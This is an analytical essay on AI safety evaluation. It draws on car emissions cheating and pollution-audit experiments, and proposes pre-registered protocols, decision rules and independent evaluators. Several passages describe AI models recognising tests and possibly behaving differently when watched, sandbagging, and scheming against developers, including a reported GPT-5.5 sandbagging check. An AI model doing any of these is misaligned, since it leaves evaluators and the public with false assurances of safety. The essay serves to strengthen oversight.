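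Other manufacturers have used cruder methods. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to run a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which it wasn't during official tests at the time. The richer mixture produced excess carbon monoxide, and the company paid an $11 million fine. In a Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a timer that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, several minutes longer than the European test cycle. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, but a timer that outlasts the test works without detecting it.

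### Three cars on the road

CAFEE, the emissions research centre at West Virginia University, did the study that exposed Volkswagen. CAFEE (2019) later wrote that the ICCT had wanted the study to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low nitrogen oxide emissions, and had expected to find the proof in the United States, where limits were stricter.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. They drove the cars on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and up and down hills, and took one on a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Two were Volkswagens. One exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times, and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit except on the hills.

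The team also ran the two Volkswagens through the official cycle at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, where both emitted half the limit or less. The cars had shown no faults, and the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone, and warned against generalising from three cars. But because they had tested the same two cars on the road and in the laboratory, a fault was unlikely to explain the difference in results.

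California's regulator, working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran further tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered fixes that would not have worked. The regulators then threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee ignored a script that supervisors had approved and told California officials that the cars treated emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

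Exposing Volkswagen's cheating took road tests by outsiders, regulators who kept asking questions and could block sales, and an employee who disobeyed orders. The road tests alone showed only a discrepancy, which Volkswagen spent a year explaining away.

The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September. It also told all carmakers that it was adding checks to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. By then Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 affected cars in the United States. As the case came to light, around 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017 and accepted a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with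 Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. It also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years.

In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. That August, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer cannot escape liability for an illegal defeat device just because an authority approved the car. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer that misled an evaluator from using the evaluator's approval as a defence.

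### Did the reforms close the gap?

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old laboratory cycle with a more demanding one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. The new rules have tighter tolerances, which the EU warned "should not be exploited". They also specify the test more fully, so that independent parties can reproduce an approval result. But the EU was still amending the procedure in 2023 to remove flexibilities.

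The new test cycle greatly narrowed the gap between official and real-world fuel use. In German drivers' fuel records, the gap was 37% for cars registered in 2016. For cars registered between 2021 and 2023, it was 11% to 12%, according to Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*. The results were less favourable in data from the fuel-use meters that new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021, which Díaz and colleagues analysed for nearly 8 million cars.

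| Year of registration | Gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The carmakers' association had objected to an earlier ICCT study, saying that drivers' own records were not fully representative, as reported in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. It was right about that, but the official meters show a larger gap between real and advertised emissions than the drivers' records do. The Commission's figures for 2021 put the gap at 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The rise from 18% to 19% is weak evidence of a trend because it is so small and the 2023 data cover only 13% of the petrol and diesel cars registered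 that year. But drivers' records also show a gradual increase, so the gap is probably widening again slowly.

The reform failed for plug-in hybrids. These cars can run on a battery or on fuel, and the official calculation assumes that owners drive on electricity much more than they do. This assumption distorted the result far more than all the old tolerances combined. Cars registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official value. The figure for 2024 was six times, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of EU data by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

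The EU corrected the assumption in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. But electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reported in June that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections. The Commission has until 31 December 2026 to propose a way of using the meter data to adjust manufacturers' official averages, according to the European Environment Agency.

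The EU also introduced road tests for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, so software like Volkswagen's has no fixed schedule to match. A manufacturer could still tune its cars to the range of conditions the rules permit, and the road tests don't set a car's official fuel figure.

In 2018 the EU adopted a new approval regulation, which has applied since September 2020. National authorities must now test a minimum number of cars already on the market each year, and the Commission can test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. The manufacturer still chooses where to apply for approval and pays for the testing, so most of the original conflict of interest remains, but others can now check the result afterwards. That seems a reasonable compromise if the authorities run the checks, though nobody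 imposed the heavy fines available under the American law on posting clinical trial results.

### A model can recognise a test by itself

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its training data include published descriptions of AI tests, and many test scenarios look artificial because they offer an easy chance to misbehave and lack the incidental details of real situations.

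Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have repeatedly reported that leading models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In experiments, models have distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that goes with this recognition, models sometimes behaved somewhat worse. Recognising a test is a bigger problem when the test measures a model's behaviour than when it measures its abilities, but it also affects a dangerous-capability evaluation if the model holds back.

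A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and if it does, the developer may not know. But its score can still mislead as Volkswagen's emissions results did, by making the model look safer than it is outside the test.

Test recognition is also harder to find in an AI model than in a car. Contag and colleagues searched the cars' software for stored distance patterns and found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 926 versions they examined. Nobody can yet search an AI model that way. Evaluators can read a model's reasoning, as several groups did with GPT-5, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

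American emissions law requires a manufacturer to describe and justify every feature that changes the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or other conditions. Whether the feature counts as a defeat device depends largely on its effect in normal driving, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to report any evidence that its model recognises tests, and how the model's behaviour then changes, whether or not the developer caused it. Leaving out an effect the developer had noticed would be selective reporting, while training the model to behave differently in tests would be fraud.

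### Checking the product that customers get

Most of the car reforms have a possible counterpart in AI testing.

| Reform for cars | Problem it addresses | Counterpart for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New laboratory cycle | Unrealistic conditions and wide tolerances | A realistic harness and budget, set by someone other than the developer |
| Road tests | Cars tuned to one known schedule | Varied tests built from real use |
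| Fuel meters in cars | Official figures that drift away from reality | Published rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use |
| Checks on cars already sold | Specially prepared test cars | Unannounced tests of the released model |

OpenAI's registered forecasting study is a step towards both the road test and the fuel meter, since it used real conversations and checked its forecasts against behaviour after release. But fuel meters work because cars burn fuel whenever they are driven. A catastrophic cyberattack would be rare, so a low rate of problems in ordinary use gives little evidence about the risk of one.

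Unannounced checks are the most useful of these ideas and among the cheapest. In 2015 Tietge and colleagues recommended that independent bodies test randomly selected production cars. An AI evaluator could open an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer, and repeat the main tests on the public model. This could reveal that the released version was more capable than the officially tested checkpoint, that its safeguards were weaker than the developer had described, or that the developer had changed them since launch. Chatbot Arena exposed the Llama 4 discrepancy in a similar way.

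Automated filters may block evaluators who repeatedly ask for help with cyberattacks, so developers would have to agree in advance not to punish such testing, without knowing when it would happen. The public safeguards would stay on, which could hide some of the model's abilities. The model may also detect that it is being tested, whoever runs the test.

Such checks also come too late for a model that may be dangerous before release, as Astra was thought to be, because outsiders have no product to test. The nearest equivalent inside a company would be an embedded evaluator who chooses which model and records to inspect without warning the company.

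California's regulator could also block sales of Volkswagen's next models, and the company admitted its cheating only after the regulator threatened to use that power. An evaluator that finds a discrepancy in a released AI model can usually only publish the finding, if its contract allows.

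## How should a dangerous-capability protocol be fixed before testing begins?

A developer and an outside evaluator can fix a protocol in ten steps. Drug regulators, journals and some AI researchers already use most of these steps, though rarely all of them together.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| 1. State the safety claim | Calling a model safe without saying why its score is reassuring |
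| 2. Name the primary outcome | Outcome switching |
| 3. Fix the checkpoint rule | Testing a weaker version than the one people will use |
| 4. Set a minimum elicitation effort | A low score that comes from a poor harness or a small budget |
| 5. Choose the decision rule | Deciding what a score means after seeing it |
| 6. List the permitted amendments | Convenient changes halfway through the test |
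| 7. Deposit the plan | Rewriting or backdating the plan |
| 8. Test | Correcting only the errors that raised the score |
| 9. Compare the plan with the report | Departures from the plan that nobody notices |
| 10. Publish | Burying an unwelcome result |

Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of the break-ins in a set of practice networks. The company wants to show that its new model is below that level. An outside evaluator will run the test and can refuse a plan it considers too weak.

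### A claim that the test could refute

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. In one example from biology, researchers find that treated cells contain less of a protein and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells might be making as much of the protein as before and breaking it down faster.

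The company in the example could make the same kind of mistake by measuring break-ins and claiming that its model "poses no serious cyber risk". That claim is also too vague for any score to contradict. A better claim would be that, with the tools and money of an organised criminal group, the model can take over fewer than half of the small company networks of a stated type. This specifies the attacker, resources, target and success rate. It also supplies the link between result and conclusion that *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found missing from most developers' reports.

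The claim still depends on assumptions, which the plan should list. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and defend such assumptions. In the example, the company assumes that it has thought of the important kinds of attack, that the practice networks are a fair proxy for real ones, and that the testers will bring out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers can't currently justify many such assumptions well, and want regulators to halt development when developers can't justify them. Applied literally, that rule might stop most work on frontier models. A milder rule would have developers narrow the claim until they can defend its assumptions, for example by dropping the word "company" if nobody can show that the practice networks resemble a company's.

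The right test setup also depends on what evaluators want to claim. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. To find out what a model can do, evaluators need the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly build. To test safeguards, they need the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could make. To compare models, they need the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, even if a shared harness understates what some of the models can do. A company that presents a comparison score as the limit of its model's ability is making a claim the test wasn't designed to support.

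The company's claim is about the model's ability, so the evaluator turns the safeguards off. The primary outcome is the number of networks, out of 100, that the model takes over completely at least once in ten attempts. The report can also give the average share of stages completed and the success rate on a single attempt, but neither can replace the primary outcome if that result is unfavorable.

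### Which version, and how much effort

The final version of a model may not exist when the two sides write the plan, so the plan needs a rule for choosing which version to test. In the example, the evaluator tests the most capable version available on the day testing starts. If further training raises the model's score on an agreed benchmark by more than two points, the evaluator repeats the test on fresh tasks.

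The evaluator also needs a way to tell model versions apart. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that a developer may have a commercial reason to swap versions between a test and a launch, because the version that sells best may not do best in an audit. It suggests giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would reveal nothing about how the model works but would show whether two evaluators, or an evaluator and a customer, had used the same one.

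Testing only the release version would be too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. It cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. The plan should therefore require a test before wide internal use as well as before launch.

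The minimum elicitation effort must be specific enough to check. In the example, the evaluator must use a harness at least as good as the one the company used to get its advertised scores, allow at least 100 million tokens per attempt, and spend at least a week adapting the harness to the model. The evaluator may exceed any of these minimums.

The plan also has to cover the case where the score is still rising when the token budget runs out. Suppose the model takes over 28 networks with 25 million tokens per attempt, 34 with 50 million and 40 with 100 million. Another doubling might well take it past 41, the maximum under the example's decision rule. If the last doubling added more than, say, three networks, the plan can forbid the company to claim that the model is below the threshold. The company would then have to pay for a longer test or limit its claim to attackers who can't afford more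 than 100 million tokens per attempt.

OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. At $10 per attempt, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would produce a success for about $10,000 on average. An organised criminal group could easily afford that, even though the success rate looks harmless.

### At most 41 successes in 100

A model whose true success rate is 55% will score below 50% by luck in about one in seven 100-task tests. The decision rule therefore has to require a score far enough below 50% that luck is unlikely to explain it.

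A common way to decide whether a model is below the threshold is to use the upper 95% one-sided confidence bound on its success rate. This bound is the highest true success rate at which a model would score as low as the tested model did, or lower, at least 5% of the time. The company may declare its model below the threshold only if the bound is under 50%.

The highest passing score depends on how a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would perform. Its chance of k or fewer successes on 100 independent tasks equals the chance of k or fewer heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. That chance is 4.4% for k = 41 and 6.7% for k = 42, so the rule allows at most 41 successes. With 400 tasks, the chance is just under 5% for 183 or fewer successes and about 6% for 184 or fewer, so the rule allows at most 183, or nearly 46%.

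Under this rule, the model at 55% passes a 100-task test only about 0.3% of the time. If the company secretly ran ten independent tests and reported the lowest score, the model would still pass only about 3% of the time. If any score below 50% were enough to pass, that figure would be about 76%.

The next table gives the chance that the company can declare a model below the threshold.

| True success rate | 20 tasks, at most 5 successes | 100 tasks, at most 41 | 400 tasks, at most 183 |
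| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 42% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 13% | 62% | 99% |
| 45% | 6% | 24% | 64% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 55% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

A small test mainly hurts a developer whose model really is below the threshold. If the model's true success rate is 40%, it has a 13% chance of passing with 20 tasks and a 99% chance with 400. Such a developer therefore has a good reason to pay for the larger test.

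Reversing the burden of proof reverses the company's incentive. Suppose the company may treat its model as below the threshold unless the test shows, with the same confidence, that it is above. With 20 tasks, that takes at least 15 successes, and a model with a true success rate of 55% would fall short 94% of the time. It would fall short 76% of the time with 100 tasks and 36% with 400, so the company would do best with the smallest test it could get away with.

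With 100 tasks, a score from 42 to 58 doesn't settle whether the model is below the threshold. The plan has to specify what happens then, or the company will decide after seeing the score. In the example, the stronger safeguards apply until a better test shows that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI did much the same with Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities.

The confidence bound accounts only for chance variation in the results. If a poor harness lowers the model's success rate from 55% to 35%, the model passes the 100-task test about 91% of the time and the 400-task test almost every time. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, and it makes the biased result more convincing. The minimum effort and the rule about rising scores have to guard against weak elicitation. They do this less reliably than the bound guards against chance, because nobody can calculate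 how much better the model would have done with a different harness.

The limit of 41 also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 networks come in 20 groups of 5 similar networks, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians then divide the number of tasks by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the test gives about as much information as 33 independent tasks, and the limit falls to about 35 successes. The evaluator should estimate the correlation from earlier models and put the adjusted limit in the plan.

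A company that just misses the limit will want to add more tasks. If it may check the score after 100, 200, 300 and 400 tasks and stop as soon as it passes, a model exactly at the threshold will pass about twice as often as the intended 5%. A plan can allow one extension by making both limits stricter. Allowing at most 39 successes in 100 tasks, or at most 179 in total after an extension to 400, keeps the overall chance of passing such a model below 5%.

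### Amendments, and plans that go out of date

AI models change quickly, so a test plan may be out of date before testing begins. A better harness may appear, or the model may turn out to work well with a tool nobody had considered. Barnett and Thiergart list reliable forecasts of future capabilities among the things evaluations can't provide, so careful planning won't remove the problem.

The plan can set stricter rules for changes that could lower the score than for those that could raise it. The evaluator may add attempts, tools or tokens at any time, as long as it dates and explains the change. A change that could lower the score, such as a smaller budget or the removal of a task, requires a reason listed in the plan and the evaluator's written consent before anyone involved knows the results. The listed reasons might include a missing file that makes a network impossible to solve, or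 a long outage on the company's servers.

An evaluator that is free to strengthen the test and wants an alarming result could keep trying new setups until one produces it by chance. The report should therefore give the planned result separately from the results of any stronger setup. If only the stronger setup puts the model over the threshold, the evaluator should repeat the test with that setup on new tasks before drawing a conclusion.

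The plan also needs an expiry date, perhaps three months after it is deposited, because a safety claim should depend on current tools. An evaluator can still keep one fixed set of tasks for years to measure progress.

### Dating a plan without revealing it

A detailed plan could help attackers, but the two sides can prove when they wrote it without making it public.

One method is to deposit the protocol under seal, as in the proposal for a secure registry at AISI. A body that both sides trust records the date, opens the protocol after the test and compares it with the report.

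A cryptographic fingerprint, also called a hash, removes the need to trust whoever keeps the file containing the test plan. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to write a second file with the same string. The evaluator publishes the string before the test and the plan afterwards. Anyone can run SHA-256 on the plan and check that the result matches the published string.

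If most of the plan follows a standard form, an outsider could guess its contents by trying different numbers until the fingerprint matched. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint, then reveals that string with the plan. It can also fingerprint each part of the plan separately, using a different random string for each, so that it can later reveal the decision rule and keep the attack methods secret.

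A dishonest developer could publish fingerprints of ten different plans and reveal only the one that suited the result. A public registry can prevent this by listing every fingerprint filed for a model and marking those whose plans are never revealed.

A fingerprint also can't show that the developer hadn't already run the test in private. The plan should therefore include a signed list of every earlier run of a similar test on the same model or its checkpoints, with the scores. The list makes it riskier to hide an unfavourable run, because a developer that leaves one out has made a false statement. An embedded evaluator could compare the list with the company's computing records. The evaluator could also fingerprint the model file itself, which would be harder to fake than a version ID that the company assigns.

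### Why some tasks must stay hidden

The company has to know the decision rule in advance, but it shouldn't see all the tasks. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as a "mutual" privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. For example, the evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, which the company would prefer not to share. The company also has reason to inspect the tasks for errors, which the evaluator would prefer not to allow.

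Bucknall and colleagues give three reasons for an evaluator to keep parts of its test secret:

- The developer might train a later model on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then no longer measure how the model handles new problems.
- Tasks about cyberattacks or other national-security matters may contain dangerous information.
- A developer that knows the scoring method can build a model to satisfy it.

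Ordinary training on the tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation would usually raise the model's score and make it look more dangerous, which the developer doesn't want. But the developer could train the model to refuse or fail those particular tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. Keeping the tasks hidden makes this much harder, because the developer would have to weaken the skill in general to lower the score, and that would also make the model safer.

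The evaluator in the example writes 150 networks by the same method, picks 50 at random for the company to see, and hides the other 100. The company can point out errors in the 50 practice networks and help adapt the harness to them. The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of the hidden set before the test, so the company can later confirm that nobody replaced the hidden networks with harder ones.

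Keeping tasks hidden during the test is difficult because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can record everything the evaluator sends. Bucknall and colleagues link this problem to the decision to test OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI tasks rather than the fully hidden one. They discuss cryptographic and hardware-based methods as possible solutions. Until such methods work for the largest models, an evaluator should treat every task it has sent as exposed and write new ones for the next test. Replacing tasks that use elaborate networks is expensive, and changing the tasks makes results harder to compare over time.

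### Running the test and checking the report

Suppose the model takes over 44 of the 100 hidden networks. Staff read the transcripts and find four successes that came from a flaw in the scoring software. Removing them leaves 40, which would pass. But the plan requires staff to check the failures just as carefully, without knowing the running total. They find five failures in which a tool crashed and rerun the test on those networks, and the model takes over three. The final count is 43, two more than the rule allows, so the company can't declare the model below the threshold.

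Before testing begins, the plan should include rules for scoring doubtful successes. In a cyber test, for example, an unexpected route into the network could count as a success, but altering the score file would not.

The evaluator also has to check whether the model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developer to remove the skill being tested. GPT-5.5 still answered practically every question correctly. However, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these cases and in none of the comparison cases, so its correct answers are weaker evidence that it doesn't sandbag. A protocol can require a check like this and forbid a reassuring verdict if the model sandbags.

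Someone outside the testing team then compares the plan with the draft report, decision by decision, and publishes every difference. Registration in medicine and psychology did little where nobody made this comparison. The plan should also set a penalty for undisclosed changes. In the example, an undisclosed change that could have lowered the score cancels a "below threshold" verdict, and the company has to apply the safeguards until a new test is complete.

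The plan sets a publication date that doesn't depend on the result, such as 30 days after testing ends. The developer can use that time to repair weaknesses and request redactions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, accepts redactions only through a time-limited process. Redactions may protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. That list is fairly broad, and Anthropic could have argued that much of what it removed from METR's November assessment was intellectual property.

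Apollo's agreement with OpenAI specifies more clearly why material may be redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI and could publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. The terms also allow Apollo to publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

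This last term gives OpenAI some control over the evidence, but readers will at least know when the company used it. A plan could include the same right and require the report to name every question the evaluator could not assess.

### What developers and evaluators have proposed

Apollo starts from claims, as the procedure above does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

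1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims are much easier to investigate than a general claim that a model is trustworthy. A single confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third claim. If evaluators find no attempt, the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the model's activity the company recorded. The second claim needs a definition of "strong" and a decision rule before evaluators can say the evidence supports it.

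OpenAI made that claim easier to check when it adopted the list for the pilot. Apollo had drawn a conclusion about the model's tendencies, whereas OpenAI wrote that strong evaluations "do not elicit subversion", which describes test results. OpenAI's wording is more precise but less reassuring, because it would also be true of a model that behaved well only during tests.

OpenAI's playbook calls for more technical detail, with reports stating the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading scores. An evaluator could use this list as a template for steps 1 to 4, but most of it concerns what to report after testing. The playbook doesn't call for depositing a plan or setting a passing score in advance, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still choose the primary outcome after seeing the data.

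Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, such as tests of how it responds when someone asks for the correct dose of a drug. Anthropic distinguishes these from tests of specific capabilities. The advice complements OpenAI's playbook, which leaves open how outsiders should test such tendencies. Anthropic also explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on a particular set of tests. A deposited plan would show whether the evaluators chose those tests before or after seeing which model did better.

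Developers' existing policies would make poor starting points for a plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. An evaluator can't write a decision rule for a threshold like that until the company defines the word.

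Stelling and colleagues also looked for independent checks inside the companies. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Some companies have since revised their policies.

A company that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be being developed. If so, outside review of protocols could improve quickly, but the tests may take longer.

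### Is the science too young for fixed claims?

Cotra thinks talk of verification and auditing is premature. Developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor could confirm every existing claim and still miss the main danger. Cotra would rather have investigators work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks, looking for many kinds of evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

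Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from faster progress, so they may weigh safety against speed differently. And readers who can see the evidence can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

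AISI also thinks the science is too new for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, but that the tests are useful for checking companies' claims about capabilities and safety.

The objection is strongest for claims like Apollo's four, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would subvert its developers. It is weaker for many dangerous capabilities, where researchers can, for example, count how many networks a model takes over even if they disagree about what the number means for the world. But even there, a fixed plan only tests the dangers its writers thought of.

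A protocol can meet much of the objection by combining a fixed core with an open-ended part. The fixed core follows the ten steps and produces the verdict on the stated claim. In the open-ended part, evaluators spend a guaranteed share of the time and budget, perhaps a third, on whatever looks worrying, and label what they find as exploratory. These findings can overturn a reassuring verdict once the evaluators have confirmed them, but they can't produce one. For example, if evaluators discover that the model is unusually good at stealing passwords, they report it at once and add a hidden set of password-stealing tasks to the fixed core of the next round of testing.

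OpenAI's pilot includes both kinds of work, with different evaluators. Apollo assesses the four claims, while METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed access and revise its searches and experiments as it goes. But OpenAI selected the training run, so METR can't follow a lead into a different one. A developer that wants evaluators to find surprises in the open-ended part would have to let them choose where to look.

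The combined design still doesn't give evaluators enough time. With only ten business days, they might have to choose between completing the fixed core properly and investigating something strange. They would probably choose the fixed core, since the verdict depends on it.

Fixing the protocol in advance also doesn't show how practice tasks relate to real harm. In the example, an evaluator can establish that a model takes over fewer than half of the practice networks, and that nobody adjusted the test to get that answer. Whether half is the right threshold depends on facts the protocol can't supply: how well real companies defend themselves, how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

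## Who should choose the evaluator and have the final say over the protocol?

Even when a protocol is fixed in advance, it matters who writes it, who chooses the evaluator, who pays for the work, and who decides what the public sees. In an in-house test, the developer does all four. In most outside tests so far, the evaluator has written much of the protocol, but the developer has chosen the evaluator and kept some control over the report.

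Taking one power away from a developer may achieve little, because the developer can often get the same result with another. If it can't change the protocol, it can choose an evaluator known for easy protocols. If someone else chooses the evaluator but the developer pays, it can offer a lenient evaluator more work the next year. A developer that can block publication has less need to influence the test.

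| Who might hold the power | Writing the protocol | Choosing the evaluator | Paying | Deciding on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Knows the model best, but can gain from a weak test | Can shop for a lenient evaluator | Can reward a friendly result with more work | Knows which details are dangerous, but can bury a bad result |
| Industry body | Can spread good methods, but its members prefer tests they can pass | Neutral between rivals, but not between the industry and the public | Can pool fees, so no single client matters much | Shares its members' interest in avoiding scandal |
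| Private auditors | Have the skills and can adapt quickly | Compete for clients, so leniency can win work | Need income from somewhere | Can publish only what their contracts allow |
| Government institute | Can use secret knowledge of weapons and attacks | Has no client to please, but answers to politicians | Uses public money, which a government can cut | Can withhold findings for security or political reasons |
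| Pool that assigns evaluators at random | Needs a common protocol from someone else | Prevents shopping, if it has enough evaluators | Can pay a flat fee whatever the result | Needs a separate rule |

Most of the debate about these powers relies on analogy. There is also a large randomised experiment on choosing and paying evaluators, although it concerned factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

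Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured a set list of pollutants and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

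Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably never taken the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

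- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

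Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust and soot, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

The next table combines all the pollutants, using the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

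| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Auditors under the new rules still reported too many dust and soot readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

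About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules accounted for part of the difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings were capped.

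The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their water or electricity. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on them.

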